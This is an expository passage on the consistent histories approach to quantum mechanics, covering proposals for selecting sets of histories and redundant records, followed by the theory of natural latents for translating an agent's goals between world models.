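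Kent objects more specifically that consistent histories treats contradictory and contrary conclusions differently. The consistency condition ensures that an event has the same probability in every set that includes it, so if one set makes P certain, no other set can make 1 − P certain from the same data. Kent asks why a theory that rules out contradictory conclusions should allow contrary ones. Griffiths and Hartle see no need to treat the two cases alike, because P and 1 − P always belong to the same sets but contrary projectors need not. Kent answers that this only restates how the formalism works.

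Griffiths and Hartle have a reasonable case that the condition was meant only to give each event a single probability, and being in box 1 and being in box 2 are different events. But the approach also has to make sense as an account of what happened. Its supporters like that it lets experimenters say a particle was already heading for the detector that later caught it. Kent points out in *Quantum Histories and Their Implications* that few experimenters would also want to say that the entire beam took one path through the apparatus and, in an equally valid picture, that it all took another.

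In *Quantum Physics and Human Language*, Hartle accepts that one can't say that something happened without saying in which set it happened, and compares this to the word "now" in relativity. Whether astronauts on Saturn's moon Titan are eating breakfast now depends on a convention about which distant events count as simultaneous. The comparison is helpful but has an important limit. The box-1 and box-2 sets have no common description comparable to relativity's single spacetime, from which one can work out what is happening "now" under any convention.

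Halliwell would relax the single framework rule and let people combine conclusions from different sets whenever some joint probability distribution reproduces the probabilities in each. Suppose a spin starts as up along z and a later measurement finds it up along x. In between, it is certainly up along z in one consistent set and certainly up along x in another. The two sets are incompatible, but a distribution in which the spin is up along both axes reproduces the probabilities in each, so Halliwell's rule allows both conclusions to be combined. The boxes have no such joint distribution, so the rule doesn't allow it there. Halliwell regards the absence of a joint distribution as a measure of how quantum a system is, and doesn't claim to have found a way to select the right set.

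### Ordered and preclusive sets

Another response is to allow fewer sets of histories. Kent starts from the everyday assumption that a particle in one region is also in any larger region that contains it. The three-box example violates this assumption. In the box-1 set, the history "in box 1, then |f⟩" has probability 1/9. In the box-2 set, the history "in box 1 or box 3, then |f⟩" has probability 0, even though its region includes box 1.

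Kent therefore calls a consistent history ordered if no less specific consistent history has a lower probability and no more specific one has a higher probability, even among histories from other sets. An ordered consistent set contains only such histories. This excludes both the box-1 set and the box-2 set. It also rules out contrary inferences in general, because any such inference requires a less specific history to have a lower probability than a more specific one.

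Kent doesn't know whether the set that describes the familiar world is ordered. In a simple model, a spin interacts with one particle after another, and each particle acts as a pointer that measures the spin along some axis. The set that describes the pointer readings is ordered. But Kent warns that real quasiclassical physics is more complicated than such models.

If the familiar set were not ordered, even routine scientific reasoning would be in doubt. Someone who sees a mark on a photographic plate doesn't know exactly which projector represents the event, so they assume only that the photon landed somewhere in a small region. They take for granted that the probability of the exact event lies between the probabilities of a narrower and a broader description. This can fail when the exact event belongs to a different set from those two descriptions.

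Wallden (2014) proposes a weaker test in *Contrary Inferences in Consistent Histories and a Set Selection Criterion*. Wallden argues that probabilities between 0 and 1 may express what someone knows, but that an event with probability 0 doesn't happen, so nothing that falls entirely within it should have a chance of happening. A consistent set is preclusive if no history with non-zero probability is part of a history whose squared length is zero.

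In the box example, once we fix the final state, "in box 1 or 3" and "in box 2 or 3" both have squared length zero, yet together they cover every possibility. Wallden calls this a zero cover. A zero cover can't occur in classical probability, because all the possibilities together would have probability 0 instead of 1. Wallden proves that a zero cover of two histories always produces a contrary inference. In a three-slit version of the example, the only preclusive set is the trivial one, which doesn't specify a slit.

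Every ordered set is preclusive, but some preclusive sets are not ordered. In Wallden's example with three detailed histories, h₁, h₂ and h₃, h₁ has probability 1/3 in one consistent set, but "h₁ or h₂" has probability only 1/4 in another. Kent's test excludes both sets, while Wallden's allows both because neither probability is zero. Wallden considers this an advantage, since a stricter test might also exclude the set that describes everyday objects. Wallden's test is also easier to apply, because it only requires checking for histories with squared length zero.

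Both tests remove the conflict over the boxes without solving the set selection problem. Kent says that far too many ordered sets remain, and he doesn't propose them as a fundamental interpretation of quantum theory. Wallden's test can leave even more. In one small model of a particle that hops between two sites, it excludes none of the 43 consistent sets. Wallden expects that most preclusive sets can't be compared with one another or interpreted in terms of familiar large-scale variables.

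## Which coarse-grainings physics can single out

Kent's and Wallden's tests rule out some consistent sets of histories but leave far too many. Other physicists have looked for a rule that leaves a single set, or a group of sets so alike that the choice between them hardly matters. The most developed proposals favour either slow, coarse variables, which stay consistent when the initial state changes, or events that leave many separate records.

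### Early selection rules

Kent and McElwaine's "prediction algorithms" were attempts to compute a set of histories from the state itself. They need a division of the world into two parts, such as a system and its environment. Any state vector of two parts is a sum of matched pairs,

|ψ⟩ = √p₁ |a₁⟩|b₁⟩ + √p₂ |a₂⟩|b₂⟩ + …,

where |a₁⟩|b₁⟩ means that one part is in state a₁ and the other in b₁. The a states are perpendicular to each other, and so are the b states. Physicists call this the Schmidt decomposition. The algorithms follow the state through time and use the decomposition to choose projectors that keep the set consistent. Kent and McElwaine tried several versions on simple models and ran into difficulties in making the idea precise. One difficulty is easy to see: if two of the weights p are equal, infinitely many choices of pairs fit the same state.

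In the late 1990s, Charis Anastopoulos proposed preferring sets of histories that follow classical mechanics. This favours the familiar world, but it assumes the classical behaviour that other physicists had hoped to derive. In 2016, Riedel and colleagues cited more than a dozen papers on selection principles, from inside and outside the consistent histories approach, and noted that none of the principles had gained broad support.

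### Slow, coarse variables

Strasberg and colleagues take up an idea that Nico van Kampen published in 1954. If the few coarse variables tracked in a large system change slowly and the untracked details are irregular, the details have time to randomise, and interference between histories should mostly cancel. They tested this on a computer by solving the Schrödinger equation exactly for a system described by a single state vector.

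In their model, two identical objects, A and B, exchange energy through a weak contact, and their total energy is fixed. The coarse-graining has three classes: A has more energy, B has more energy, or they have the same amount. The equal class contains 60% of the dimensions of the Hilbert space and the other two contain 20% each, since there are usually more ways to share energy evenly. The transition strengths are random, a standard way to imitate a complicated system without modelling its particles.

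The histories specify the class at up to five moments, separated by about a seventh of the time the energy takes to even out. Three classes at five moments give 3⁵ = 243 histories. Histories that end in different classes can't interfere, which leaves 9,720 pairs that might. For each pair, Strasberg and colleagues divided the overlap of the two branch states by the product of their lengths. The result is 0 if the histories don't interfere and 1 if they interfere completely.

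They repeated this for Hilbert spaces with dimensions D from 5 to 50,000. The average interference fell roughly as D^−0.5, as expected for vectors that point in random directions. The overlap of two such vectors is a sum of D terms, each about 1/D in size with a random sign. Most of the terms cancel, so the sum's size is about √D × 1/D = 1/√D.

An average can hide a few bad cases, so they also computed a worst case. Suppose an experimenter measures the class at only some of the five times. One can calculate the probabilities of the results directly from quantum theory, or by adding up the probabilities of the histories as if they never interfered. The worst case is the largest difference Δ between the two distributions, over all choices of times that include the last. An experimenter who has to guess from one run which distribution is correct will be wrong with probability at least (1 − Δ)/2,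 so when Δ is small, guessing is hardly better than tossing a coin.

The table gives the exponents α in the fitted law D^−α. The last column, an added calculation, shows how much the average interference shrinks when D grows 10,000-fold.

| Setting | α, average | α, worst case | Average shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak contact, random initial state | 0.5 | 0.4 | 100 |
| Weak contact, initial state with a definite total energy | 0.44 | 0.2 | 58 |
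| Contact ten times stronger, random initial state | about 0.15 | about 0 | 4 |

(The figures for strong contact are for histories of three or more times on average, and for five times in the worst case.)

D grows exponentially with the number of particles, so even an exponent of 0.2 would make interference undetectable in an everyday object. With strong contact, the worst case may not shrink at all. The three classes are just as coarse as before, but energy now moves between A and B quickly. The variables therefore have to be slow as well as coarse.

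The interference kept falling in the same way when Strasberg and colleagues varied the spacing of the times, the energy levels and the type of random numbers, and when they rotated the projectors slightly. They propose that slow, coarse variables form a "stability island", a large region of approximately consistent sets that stay consistent for almost any initial state and choice of times.

They contrast this with sets that are exactly consistent but fragile. For example, one can add a projector that tests whether the universe is in exactly the state |ψ⟩ that the Schrödinger equation predicts for a given moment. The answer is certainly yes, so adding the projector causes no interference. But if the initial state had been slightly different, the same projector would generally cause interference. Also, no human instrument could measure this projector, and a photon arriving from a previously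 unseen star would change the state anyone has access to.

Dowker and Kent's argument about the future depends on similarly fragile projectors, although Strasberg and colleagues don't make this connection. Dowker and Kent extended a quasiclassical set by adding the alternatives |+⟩ and |−⟩, built from the exact branch state of one history. Each alternative is a single line in Hilbert space. If the initial state changed, several histories would usually have components along that line. Their branch states would then all point the same way, so the histories would interfere completely. Requiring stability would therefore exclude the continuations that Dowker and Kent used to show that a quasiclassical past doesn't guarantee a quasiclassical future.

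The stability island still contains many coarse-grainings, which Strasberg and colleagues consider an advantage. Two people who read a display from slightly different angles never observe exactly the same variable, yet they should agree about what it shows. In a large system, slow and coarse variables should also nearly commute, so a single set of histories could describe a flying stone's position, momentum and energy.

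Strasberg and colleagues concede that they haven't proved that most other consistent sets are fragile, but say that nobody has presented an interesting example of stable histories of a different kind. They conjecture that the set selection problem can be solved this way, but only for approximate consistency and for variables that people can perceive. Their evidence comes from random-matrix models with at most 50,000 dimensions, and extending it to tables and planets depends on how widely such models apply.

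### Chaotic and regular systems

The simulation did not settle whether the underlying motion has to be chaotic. Wang and Strasberg (2024), in *Decoherence of Histories*, studied this with a ring of 18 to 28 spins, each interacting with its neighbours. Their coarse variable was whether the left half of the ring had more upward spin than the right. By adjusting the interactions, they could make the motion either chaotic or integrable. An integrable system has so many conserved quantities that its motion stays regular.

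Each history covered three to five points in time. In the chaotic ring, the average interference fell as about D^−0.35 when the intervals between those points were short, and as about D^−0.5 when they were 20 times as long. In an integrable ring with interacting excitations, the interference fell more slowly with D, and the exponent was about zero for the long intervals. When the excitations didn't interact, the interference was larger or too erratic to fit a power law.

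The average imbalance between left and right fades in nearly the same way in the chaotic ring and the interacting integrable ring, so the two look almost the same at any single time and can be told apart only by their histories. The example also shows that decoherence at each moment doesn't guarantee consistent histories. Because the total spin is conserved, the state of either half never contains interference between different values of its own spin, but the histories of the imbalance still interfere slightly.

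Some kinds of history don't require chaos. In *Emergence of non-Markovian Decoherent Histories in Integrable Environment*, Arefyeva and Polyakov (2025) consider a small system attached to an environment of particles that don't interact with each other. They compare the system to the head of a tape recorder and the environment to the tape. Each stretch of tape approaches the head, receives a signal and moves on. Once part of the environment has moved on, the system barely affects it, so that part keeps a stable record of what the system did.

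Arefyeva and Polyakov build their histories from these records instead of from slow variables of the whole system. A recording head's field extends weakly along the entire tape, so they ignore its influence below a threshold. They say the experiment's precision determines this threshold. In their simulations, the interference between histories falls exponentially as they lower the threshold. These histories seem to be another stable kind, but the result doesn't show that they conflict with histories of slow, coarse variables.

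*Decoherent Histories from Local Spectral Dephasing in Quantum Many-Body Systems* (Gu, 2026) proves a theorem that uses a different feature of the variables. Consider a local property, such as whether one spin in a chain is up. The correlation between its present and later values is a sum of oscillations whose frequencies depend on the differences between the system's energy levels. If no narrow range of frequencies carries much of the weight, the oscillations get out of step and largely cancel, so the correlation fades. Gu proves that this spread of frequencies and the loss of correlation are equivalent in the limit of large systems. If someone observes such properties after random waiting times, it is very likely that all pairs of histories interfere only slightly, provided that the initial state is mixed enough.

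A mixed state is a probability distribution over many state vectors. Gu's bound grows with the largest weight in this distribution, and Gu notes that it is generally uninformative for a single state vector. Strasberg and colleagues insisted on a single vector because a mixture introduces classical randomness from the start, so the theorem doesn't prove their simulation result.

Histories that satisfy the theorem also needn't look classical. Because the properties no longer carry information about their past, each later result occurs about as often as its share of the Hilbert space would suggest. The histories then resemble a series of coin tosses more than the orbit of a planet. Gu warns that consistent probabilities don't imply classical predictability. A rule meant to pick out the familiar world has to require variables whose past values carry enough information to predict their later ones.

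### More histories than records

Long histories cause another problem. With three classes and ten points in time, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 histories. They cannot all be perpendicular, because even the largest space in the energy-exchange simulation has only 50,000 dimensions.

A record of a history is something in the present state that shows which history occurred. In *Approximate Decoherence, Recoherence and Records in Isolated Quantum Systems*, Strasberg and three co-authors point out that even when the chance of confusing any two particular histories is negligible, the small errors can add up and make it impossible to identify one history among all the others.

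We can estimate when reliable records run out by treating the branch states as random vectors. If two histories have an overlap of about D^−α, the chance of mistaking one for the other is roughly the square of the overlap, D^−2α. With N histories, the total chance of a mistake is about N × D^−2α, so records stop being reliable when N approaches D^2α. This limit is D for α = 0.5, but only D^0.7 for α = 0.35, or about 1,900 histories when D = 50,000.

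The paper also simulates what happens when the histories outnumber the dimensions. Some histories start to interfere again, while the rest remain approximately consistent. Those that interfere are statistical outliers, in which results occur with frequencies very different from those the Born rule predicts. An everyday object has so many dimensions that its history would have to be extremely long for this interference to appear. Even so, choosing slow and coarse variables doesn't guarantee that every history they can describe is a real alternative to the others.

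### Redundant records

Proposals based on records start from how people learn about the past. Gell-Mann and Hartle showed that if a state vector describes everything there is, every exactly consistent set of histories leaves at least one record of its histories. But this record is usually spread over the whole universe, so learning a dust grain's path from it might require measuring every photon in the room jointly. Riedel and colleagues therefore ask for redundant records, which an observer can read separately from each of many parts of the environment. Similarly, a natural latent must be readable from each part of the world alone.

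Wojciech Zurek's programme of quantum Darwinism, on which they build, measures records with entropy H, the amount of uncertainty about something. The information that a fragment F of the environment carries about a system S is

I(S:F) = H(S) + H(F) − H(S,F),

where H(S,F) is the entropy of the two taken together. F contains a record of S if I(S:F) is at least (1 − δ)H(S) for some small δ, so that measuring F removes nearly all the uncertainty about S. The redundancy is the number of separate fragments that contain such a record.

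Decoherence alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose two environment spins match if a system is in state 0 and differ if it is in state 1, and each spin on its own is equally likely to be up or down. Reading both spins reveals the system's state, but reading only one reveals nothing about it. The environment has decohered the system without leaving a separate record in either spin.

Air does something similar on a large scale. Its molecules usually decohere an object more effectively than light does, but they collide with each other and scramble the information they carry about the object. Photons scatter off the object and hardly interact with one another, so many people can each detect a few and agree on where the object is.

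Riedel and colleagues illustrate their criterion with a system that has two states, |0⟩ and |1⟩. In each of three rounds, it first goes into an equal superposition of the two. A group of three environment spins, all starting in |0⟩, then copies its state. The copying uses a controlled-not operation, which flips an environment spin if the system is in |1⟩ and leaves it alone if the system is in |0⟩. After the first round, the state is

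(|0⟩|000⟩ + |1⟩|111⟩)/√2.

After three rounds there are eight histories, each with probability 1/8. The history "0, then 1, then 0" leaves the nine environment spins in the state 000111000. One spin from each group is enough to read off the whole history, so the nine spins can be split into three fragments that each contain a complete record.

The same evolution has infinitely many incompatible consistent sets. But if we require a record in at least three separate fragments, the only branch states that remain are the eight just described and sums of them. This is because no fragment in this model can distinguish more than eight histories, and a theorem about states of three or more parts excludes any other choice of eight. An extension of the theorem covers sets of fewer than eight.

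Two records aren't enough, as a pair of spins shows:

(|z+⟩|z+⟩ + |z−⟩|z−⟩)/√2 = (|x+⟩|x+⟩ + |x−⟩|x−⟩)/√2.

Each spin is a record of the other's value along z, and equally of its value along x. A third spin breaks the tie. The state (|z+⟩|z+⟩|z+⟩ + |z−⟩|z−⟩|z−⟩)/√2 still has matching values along z, but in terms of x it becomes

½(|x+⟩|x+⟩|x+⟩ + |x+⟩|x−⟩|x−⟩ + |x−⟩|x+⟩|x−⟩ + |x−⟩|x−⟩|x+⟩).

Someone who finds the first spin in |x+⟩ can't tell whether either of the others is in |x+⟩ or |x−⟩. The three spins therefore contain redundant records of z but not of x.

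The criterion picks out the branch states but not the projectors that define them. For example, projectors on the system during each round give the same eight branches as projectors on the records afterwards. This leaves much less freedom than consistency does, because the alternative descriptions contain the same histories with the same probabilities.

### When records determine the branches

A room full of people and instruments contains records of many events, and these records can overlap in space. In *Classical Branch Structure from Spatial Redundancy in a Many-Body Wavefunction*, Riedel (2017) asks when all the recorded events fit into one description. Riedel considers a single moment and assumes only that the world consists of many small sites, such as points on a grid.

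Suppose several separate regions contain records of event A and several others contain records of event B. Riedel says that A pair-covers B if there are two records of A such that every record of B overlaps at least one of them. Riedel's main theorem is that if no recorded event pair-covers another, there is one way to divide the state vector into branches in which every record has a definite value.

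The proof uses substitution. If a record of A overlaps a record of B, their projectors may not commute, so the branch for "A and B" could depend on their order. But the projectors for all records of B have the same effect on the state. If one of these records does not overlap the records of A, one can substitute its projector for the overlapping one, swap the order, and substitute back. Repeating this for longer lists of events shows that neither the order nor the choice of records affects the branch.

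The condition is necessary for more than technical reasons. Peter Shor's error-correcting code, which can protect information in a quantum computer, in its smallest version spreads the information over nine two-state systems in a three-by-three grid. Every row is in a combination of |000⟩ and |111⟩, with either a plus or a minus sign between them, and the sign is the same in all three rows. The number of 1s in a column is either even or odd, and this parity is the same in all three columns. Each row therefore holds a record of the sign, and each column holds a record of the parity. But each row shares a system with each column, and the two properties don't commute. Larger grids can hold any number of records of both.

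For the records in Shor's code to be this numerous, each has to be long and thin enough to cross all the records of the other property. Riedel doesn't expect the results of ordinary measurements to look like this, since they leave millions of compact records in photons, displays and brains. A corollary makes the point exact. Choose a length ℓ, and count an event as recorded only if it has at least three records, each no wider than ℓ and all more than ℓ apart. Two records of one event can then touch at most two of the three records of another, so no event pair-covers another and all of them fit into one set of branches. (The paper's statement of the corollary makes ℓ a radius, but its proof needs a diameter.)

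Someone still has to choose the length ℓ. Different lengths could pick out different branches, because a single record of one event can be so large that it contains every record of another, incompatible event. Riedel suggests that ℓ might come from the state or from the greatest distance over which realistic observers can measure, and notes that about 20 centimetres would cover everything that several human brains could record. Riedel calls the length unexplained and says that a fundamental uniqueness theorem is lacking. The paper also leaves open whether the branches survive small imperfections in the records, and how they would look to observers moving at different speeds.

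Riedel's later essay *Wavefunction branches demand a definition!* (2025) still treats the definition of branches as an unsolved problem. In *Wavefunction branching* (2023), Jordan Taylor and Ian McCulloch look for components of the full state that are easy to distinguish but very hard to make interfere, instead of first dividing the world into a system and an environment. They leave open whether the resulting branches are effectively unique.

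### Consistent histories without redundant records

*Decoherent histories with(out) objectivity in a (broken) apparatus* (Ferté, Farci and Cao, 2026) shows in a solvable model that histories can be consistent without redundant records, although many physicists assumed the two go together. In the model, a measuring apparatus begins as a single two-state particle that has copied the state of the system it measures. At each step, every particle in the apparatus interacts with a new one, so the number of particles doubles, reaching N = 2^t after t steps. An angle θ sets how accurately each interaction copies, and at θ = 0 the copying is perfect.

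Ferté and colleagues follow the total magnetisation, which is the sum of the particles' values along one axis. The part that reflects the measured system, the signal, grows with the number of particles N as N^(1−x), where x = −log₂(cos θ). Random fluctuations grow as N^½, so the signal stands out if x is below ½, or θ below 45 degrees. Even a small fraction of the particles then reveals the state of the system, and the apparatus works. At 54 degrees, the signal grows only as N^0.23. After 20 steps, with about a million particles, the signal is around 25 and the fluctuations are around 1,000 (leaving out constant factors), so the apparatus is a scrambler.

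Ferté and colleagues test for consistent histories by asking whether rough measurements of the magnetisation along the way would change the statistics of a later measurement. Once the apparatus is large, the rough measurements hardly change those statistics at any angle on either side of the threshold. But measurements precise enough to count individual particles disturb what follows, and the histories are no longer consistent.

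In the working apparatus, the magnetisation settles near a random value and stays there, like a pointer, and that value carries information about the measured system. In the scrambler, the magnetisation fluctuates and soon loses its correlation with earlier values. Both systems satisfy a rule that requires only consistent histories of a coarse variable, but only the working apparatus satisfies a rule that requires redundant records of the measured system. The second rule is more useful to an observer who wants to know what happened, though the first applies to more systems, including ones whose past nobody inside them could reconstruct.

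### An environment inside the system

Both kinds of proposal must specify what absorbs the information that would otherwise cause interference. A surrounding environment usually does this, but an isolated object has none. *Emergent classicality and wavefunction branching in an isolated quantum many-body system* (Pilatowsky-Cameo, Cotler and colleagues, 2026) describes an isolated object that provides its own environment.

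The object consists of N spins. All but a few point in the same direction, and the rest form pairs whose spins cancel. The macroscopic variable is the collective spin, which is the sum of all the spins. Regular kicks make its direction move chaotically. The remaining information describes how the spins are arranged, including which ones form the cancelling pairs. Measuring the collective spin reveals nothing about this arrangement. With 100 spins and two cancelling pairs, the space for the collective spin has 97 dimensions and the space for the arrangement has 4,850.

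Pilatowsky-Cameo and colleagues add a weak, irregular interaction that makes the arrangement respond to the collective spin and so act as an environment. In a simulation of 200 spins, the collective spin closely follows a classical equation with a little random diffusion. Without the irregular interaction, the collective spin's quantum description develops regions of negative probability, which no classical description could have. Chaotic quantum systems usually stop following classical equations after a time that grows only with the logarithm of their size, but with the interaction, this one follows its classical equation for longer.

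They then divide the state into histories of the collective spin's direction. Two histories that follow different paths leave the arrangement in different states. The squared overlap of these states falls exponentially with the sum of the squared distances between the paths at each time in the histories. Nearby paths still interfere, so histories are distinct only if their paths are far enough apart.

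The argument requires the arrangement as a whole to differ between histories but, unlike Riedel's theorem, doesn't require several small groups of spins to each contain a copy of the record. The model is also deliberately idealised. Every spin interacts with every other, whereas real forces act mainly between neighbours, and the irregular interaction has a special form that keeps the total amount of spin fixed. This form allows the space to split neatly into collective spin and arrangement. Pilatowsky-Cameo and colleagues expect a more general interaction to blur this split, and suggest that in more realistic systems the classical variables would be local densities.

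The model shows that the environment doesn't have to be named in advance. Once the collective spin is chosen as the variable of interest, everything it leaves out can serve as the environment. But someone still has to choose that variable, and the model also assumes that the whole system is already divided into individual spins.

### Parts and accessible variables

Records require a division of the world into parts, since a record is information about one part that another part contains. Riedel points out that without some such structure, every state vector in a Hilbert space is equivalent to every other. For example, a pair of spins in the state (|z+⟩|z+⟩ + |z−⟩|z−⟩)/√2 can be divided into parts in different ways. If the parts are the two spins' values along z, each is a record of the other. But the parts can also be the answers to two yes-or-no questions, whether the spins agree along z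 and whether they agree along x. This division is possible because the questions commute and their four combinations of answers correspond to four perpendicular states that span the whole space. In this state both answers are certainly yes, so neither part contains information about the other.

Riedel's criterion assumes a division based on space rather than deriving one. This assumption is reasonable because forces act between things that are close together. Taylor and McCulloch don't separate a system from its environment, but they measure difficulty by the number of local operations, so they also need a definition of "local". Strasberg and colleagues add that some theories allow a continuum of physically equivalent ways to split the same world into a system and an environment, and that different splits favour different variables. They say that in practice one picks the split that fits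 the way one measures.

Their own proposal needs a notion of which variables are accessible, though not a division into parts. An example that isn't theirs shows why slowness and coarseness aren't enough. If we number the energy levels of an isolated system from the lowest upwards and group them into odd and even, we get a coarse-graining with only two classes. This coarse-graining is perfectly slow, because the probability of each energy level never changes, and its histories are exactly consistent for every initial state and every choice of times. Yet no one could ever notice whether the world was in an odd or an even level. In a chaotic system, this coarse-graining would also generally fail to commute with ordinary slow variables, such as the energy of one half of the system, so it need not have even an approximate common refinement with them.

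One could try to exclude the example by requiring histories to stay consistent under slight changes to the laws of motion, since such changes would reshuffle the levels. Strasberg and colleagues can exclude it more simply, because they consider only histories that are "locally and practically accessible". That condition depends on what observers can do, as the length ℓ in Riedel's corollary may. Observers with different senses or instruments could start from different lists of accessible variables. They could combine their accounts of the past into one set of histories if the variables on both lists nearly commuted. Strasberg and colleagues think this is reasonable to expect of large systems but hard to prove.

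## Natural latents: concepts that different models can translate

Redundant records let observers who look at different parts of the world agree about what happened. Redundancy can also help show whether a concept from one world model will have a counterpart in another. De Blanc wanted to translate a goal in advance into every ontology an agent might come to believe in, but the method needs both models written out in full, and it returns a map even when no good one exists. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives two conditions that require only the old model to check. If a concept meets both, every new model in a broad class contains enough information to compute it.

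### Two agents and two conditions

Wentworth and Lorell consider two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a model of the same environment. The agents divide some of what they can observe into two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as two regions of space or one object at two times. Both models assign the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂, but they may explain these observations with different latent variables, Λᴬ in Alice's model and Λᴮ in Bob's. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, whatever latent Bob uses.

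Each latent has to explain why the two parts are related. For someone who knows the latent, X₁ and X₂ must be independent:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two series of rolls of a die that may be loaded. Many sixes in the first series make many sixes in the second more likely, because they are evidence that the die is loaded towards six. But someone who already knows how the die is loaded learns nothing about the second series from the first, so the loading mediates between them.

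The other condition, redundancy, requires that each part alone determine the latent, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. In a photograph of a red bicycle, for example, any small patch of the frame shows the colour. A natural latent is a variable that meets both conditions.

### Why the conditions guarantee a translation

Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that if Λ mediates between the parts and Λ′ is redundant across them, then Λ determines Λ′. The proof is short in the exact case. Because Λ′ is redundant, it equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂), so these always match. Because Λ mediates, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Independent quantities can be certain to match only if neither varies, so each value of Λ allows only one value of Λ′.

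If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's latent mediates, then Alice's is a function of Bob's, because natural latents are redundant. This function is a deterministic translation map from Bob's ontology to Alice's. A goal U(Λᴬ) therefore has an exact value for each value of Bob's latent, without averaging over possible translations.

No weaker condition gives Alice this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because once X₁ is known it can't vary and so is independent of X₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

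When Bob uses raw observations as his latent, his model resembles the one in Rosas and colleagues' proof, which stores only past commands and sensor readings and has no variable for "the door is locked". If each of two parts of the readings shows whether the door is locked, even that model determines whether it is. The theorem does not guarantee this for a hidden lamp whose colour never affects anything the agent senses. For that lamp, two of de Blanc's maps scored equally well but gave opposite goals. Alice can tell before she sees Bob's model that he may have no way to express "the lamp is red".

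The proof requires Λ′ to be redundant, but not to mediate. Someone who cares only about the bicycle's colour therefore doesn't need a full natural latent. Patches of the photograph also share the lighting, so the colour alone doesn't mediate between them, but it still translates into any model whose latent does. Mediation makes Alice's concept complete, meaning that it determines every variable that is redundant across the same parts. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents over the same parts, each latent determines the other, so the two latents differ only in how they label the same distinctions.

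The theorem proves that a map exists but doesn't construct it. Wentworth and Lorell note that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents, over which parts of the world. Applying the result to a neural network also requires finding internal variables that mediate between the chosen observations. Whether the diamond is in the vault might depend on millions of such variables through a function that nobody can find, so the theorem doesn't solve the Alignment Research Center's problem.

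### How errors add up

Few real variables meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits how far they fall short. The mediation error is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share when one knows Λ. The redundancy error is the average uncertainty about Λ′ that remains for someone who sees only one part. With two parts,

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ mediation error + 2 × redundancy error,

where H(Λ′ | Λ) is the average uncertainty about Λ′ for someone who knows Λ.

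In their example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes whether heads or tails has the majority in each batch. Let Λ be the bias and Λ′ the majority in the first batch. The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch determines Λ′, but someone who sees only the second batch has to guess it, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. This uncertainty comes mainly from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which have a prior probability of about 0.06 and an uncertainty close to a full bit.

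The bound is therefore 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. For a yes-or-no question, someone who knows the bias and always makes the best guess will be wrong at most 6% of the time. Counting the two batches' errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits, because the first batch has no error. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, by an added calculation.

These figures are averages over what Alice and Bob expect to observe. An agent that acts on a translated goal changes what happens, and if it searches hard for high scores, it may bring about the rare cases in which the translation is wrong. A small average error is therefore less reassuring when a powerful optimiser uses the translation than when someone only wants to communicate.

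Wentworth and Lorell's main physical example is a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. The parts are well-separated chunks of the gas, each containing a great many molecules. Measuring any one chunk gives a precise estimate of the temperature, so the temperature is nearly redundant. Because the molecules move chaotically, once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one chunk gives almost no further information about another. The temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent.

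This might help de Blanc's temperature agent, although Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss it. Its designers could define the goal over the variable the chunks share instead of over atomic motion. The observables would have to be things that both classical and quantum physics describe, such as the readings of thermometers in different places, because the two theories disagree about the detailed states of atoms. Any later model that gave the same probabilities for those readings and explained why they match would have to contain the temperature in some form.

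The choice of parts affects how well this works. Wentworth and Lorell's error bound gets worse as the number of parts grows, so they prefer to treat 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500. An earlier essay, *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, describes a similar difficulty with treating each dog as a part. Dogs usually have four legs, but a particular dog may have three. Because you can't learn what dogs in general are like from a single dog, large groups of dogs would make better parts.

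### The same bits, divided differently

Two small cases show how demanding the conditions are and how much they depend on the division into parts. Neither comes from Wentworth and Lorell, but their test for exact natural latents can be used to decide both. An exact natural latent exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that shared value.

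First, let X₁ and X₂ be fair bits that agree 80% of the time. All four combinations of 0 and 1 can occur. If f₁(X₁) always equals f₂(X₂), then f₁(0) and f₁(1) both equal f₂(0), so their shared value is constant. But a constant doesn't explain why the bits tend to agree, so there is no exact natural latent. The obvious approximations are poor. A constant leaves 0.28 bits of shared information unexplained, and using X₁ as the latent leaves someone who sees only X₂ with 0.72 bits of uncertainty about it.

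Models of these bits can differ in ways that matter for a goal. One model might contain a hidden fair bit, which each observed bit matches with probability of about 0.89. Another might have a hidden variable with three values: both bits are 0 (probability 0.3), both are 1 (probability 0.3), or the bits are unrelated (probability 0.4). The two models give the same probabilities for X₁ and X₂, and both latents mediate. Suppose an agent with the first model wants the hidden bit to be 1. The second model has no exact counterpart for this goal, and observing more pairs could not show which model is right.

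In the second case, four memory cells hold two independent fair bits, a and b, and their copies, a′ and b′. The natural latent depends on which cells belong to which part.

| Parts | Natural latent |
|---|---|
| {a, b} and {a′, b′} | Both bits |
| {a, a′, b} and {b′} | The second bit only |
| {a, a′} and {b, b′} | Only a constant, with no information |
| {a}, {a′}, {b} and {b′} | None |

When each part holds one copy of each bit, either part reveals both bits. If one part instead holds both copies of one bit and the other part holds both copies of the other, the parts are independent. A constant then mediates between them, and Bob's model can leave out both bits and still explain everything the parts share.

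The finest division has no natural latent. Only a constant can be read from each of the four cells, and a constant doesn't account for the match between each bit and its copy. But any latent that makes all four cells independent has to determine both bits, because each bit is redundant across two of the cells. A goal about the first bit would therefore still carry over. For a concept to carry over, it is enough that it is redundant across two parts whose relationship the new model has to account for.

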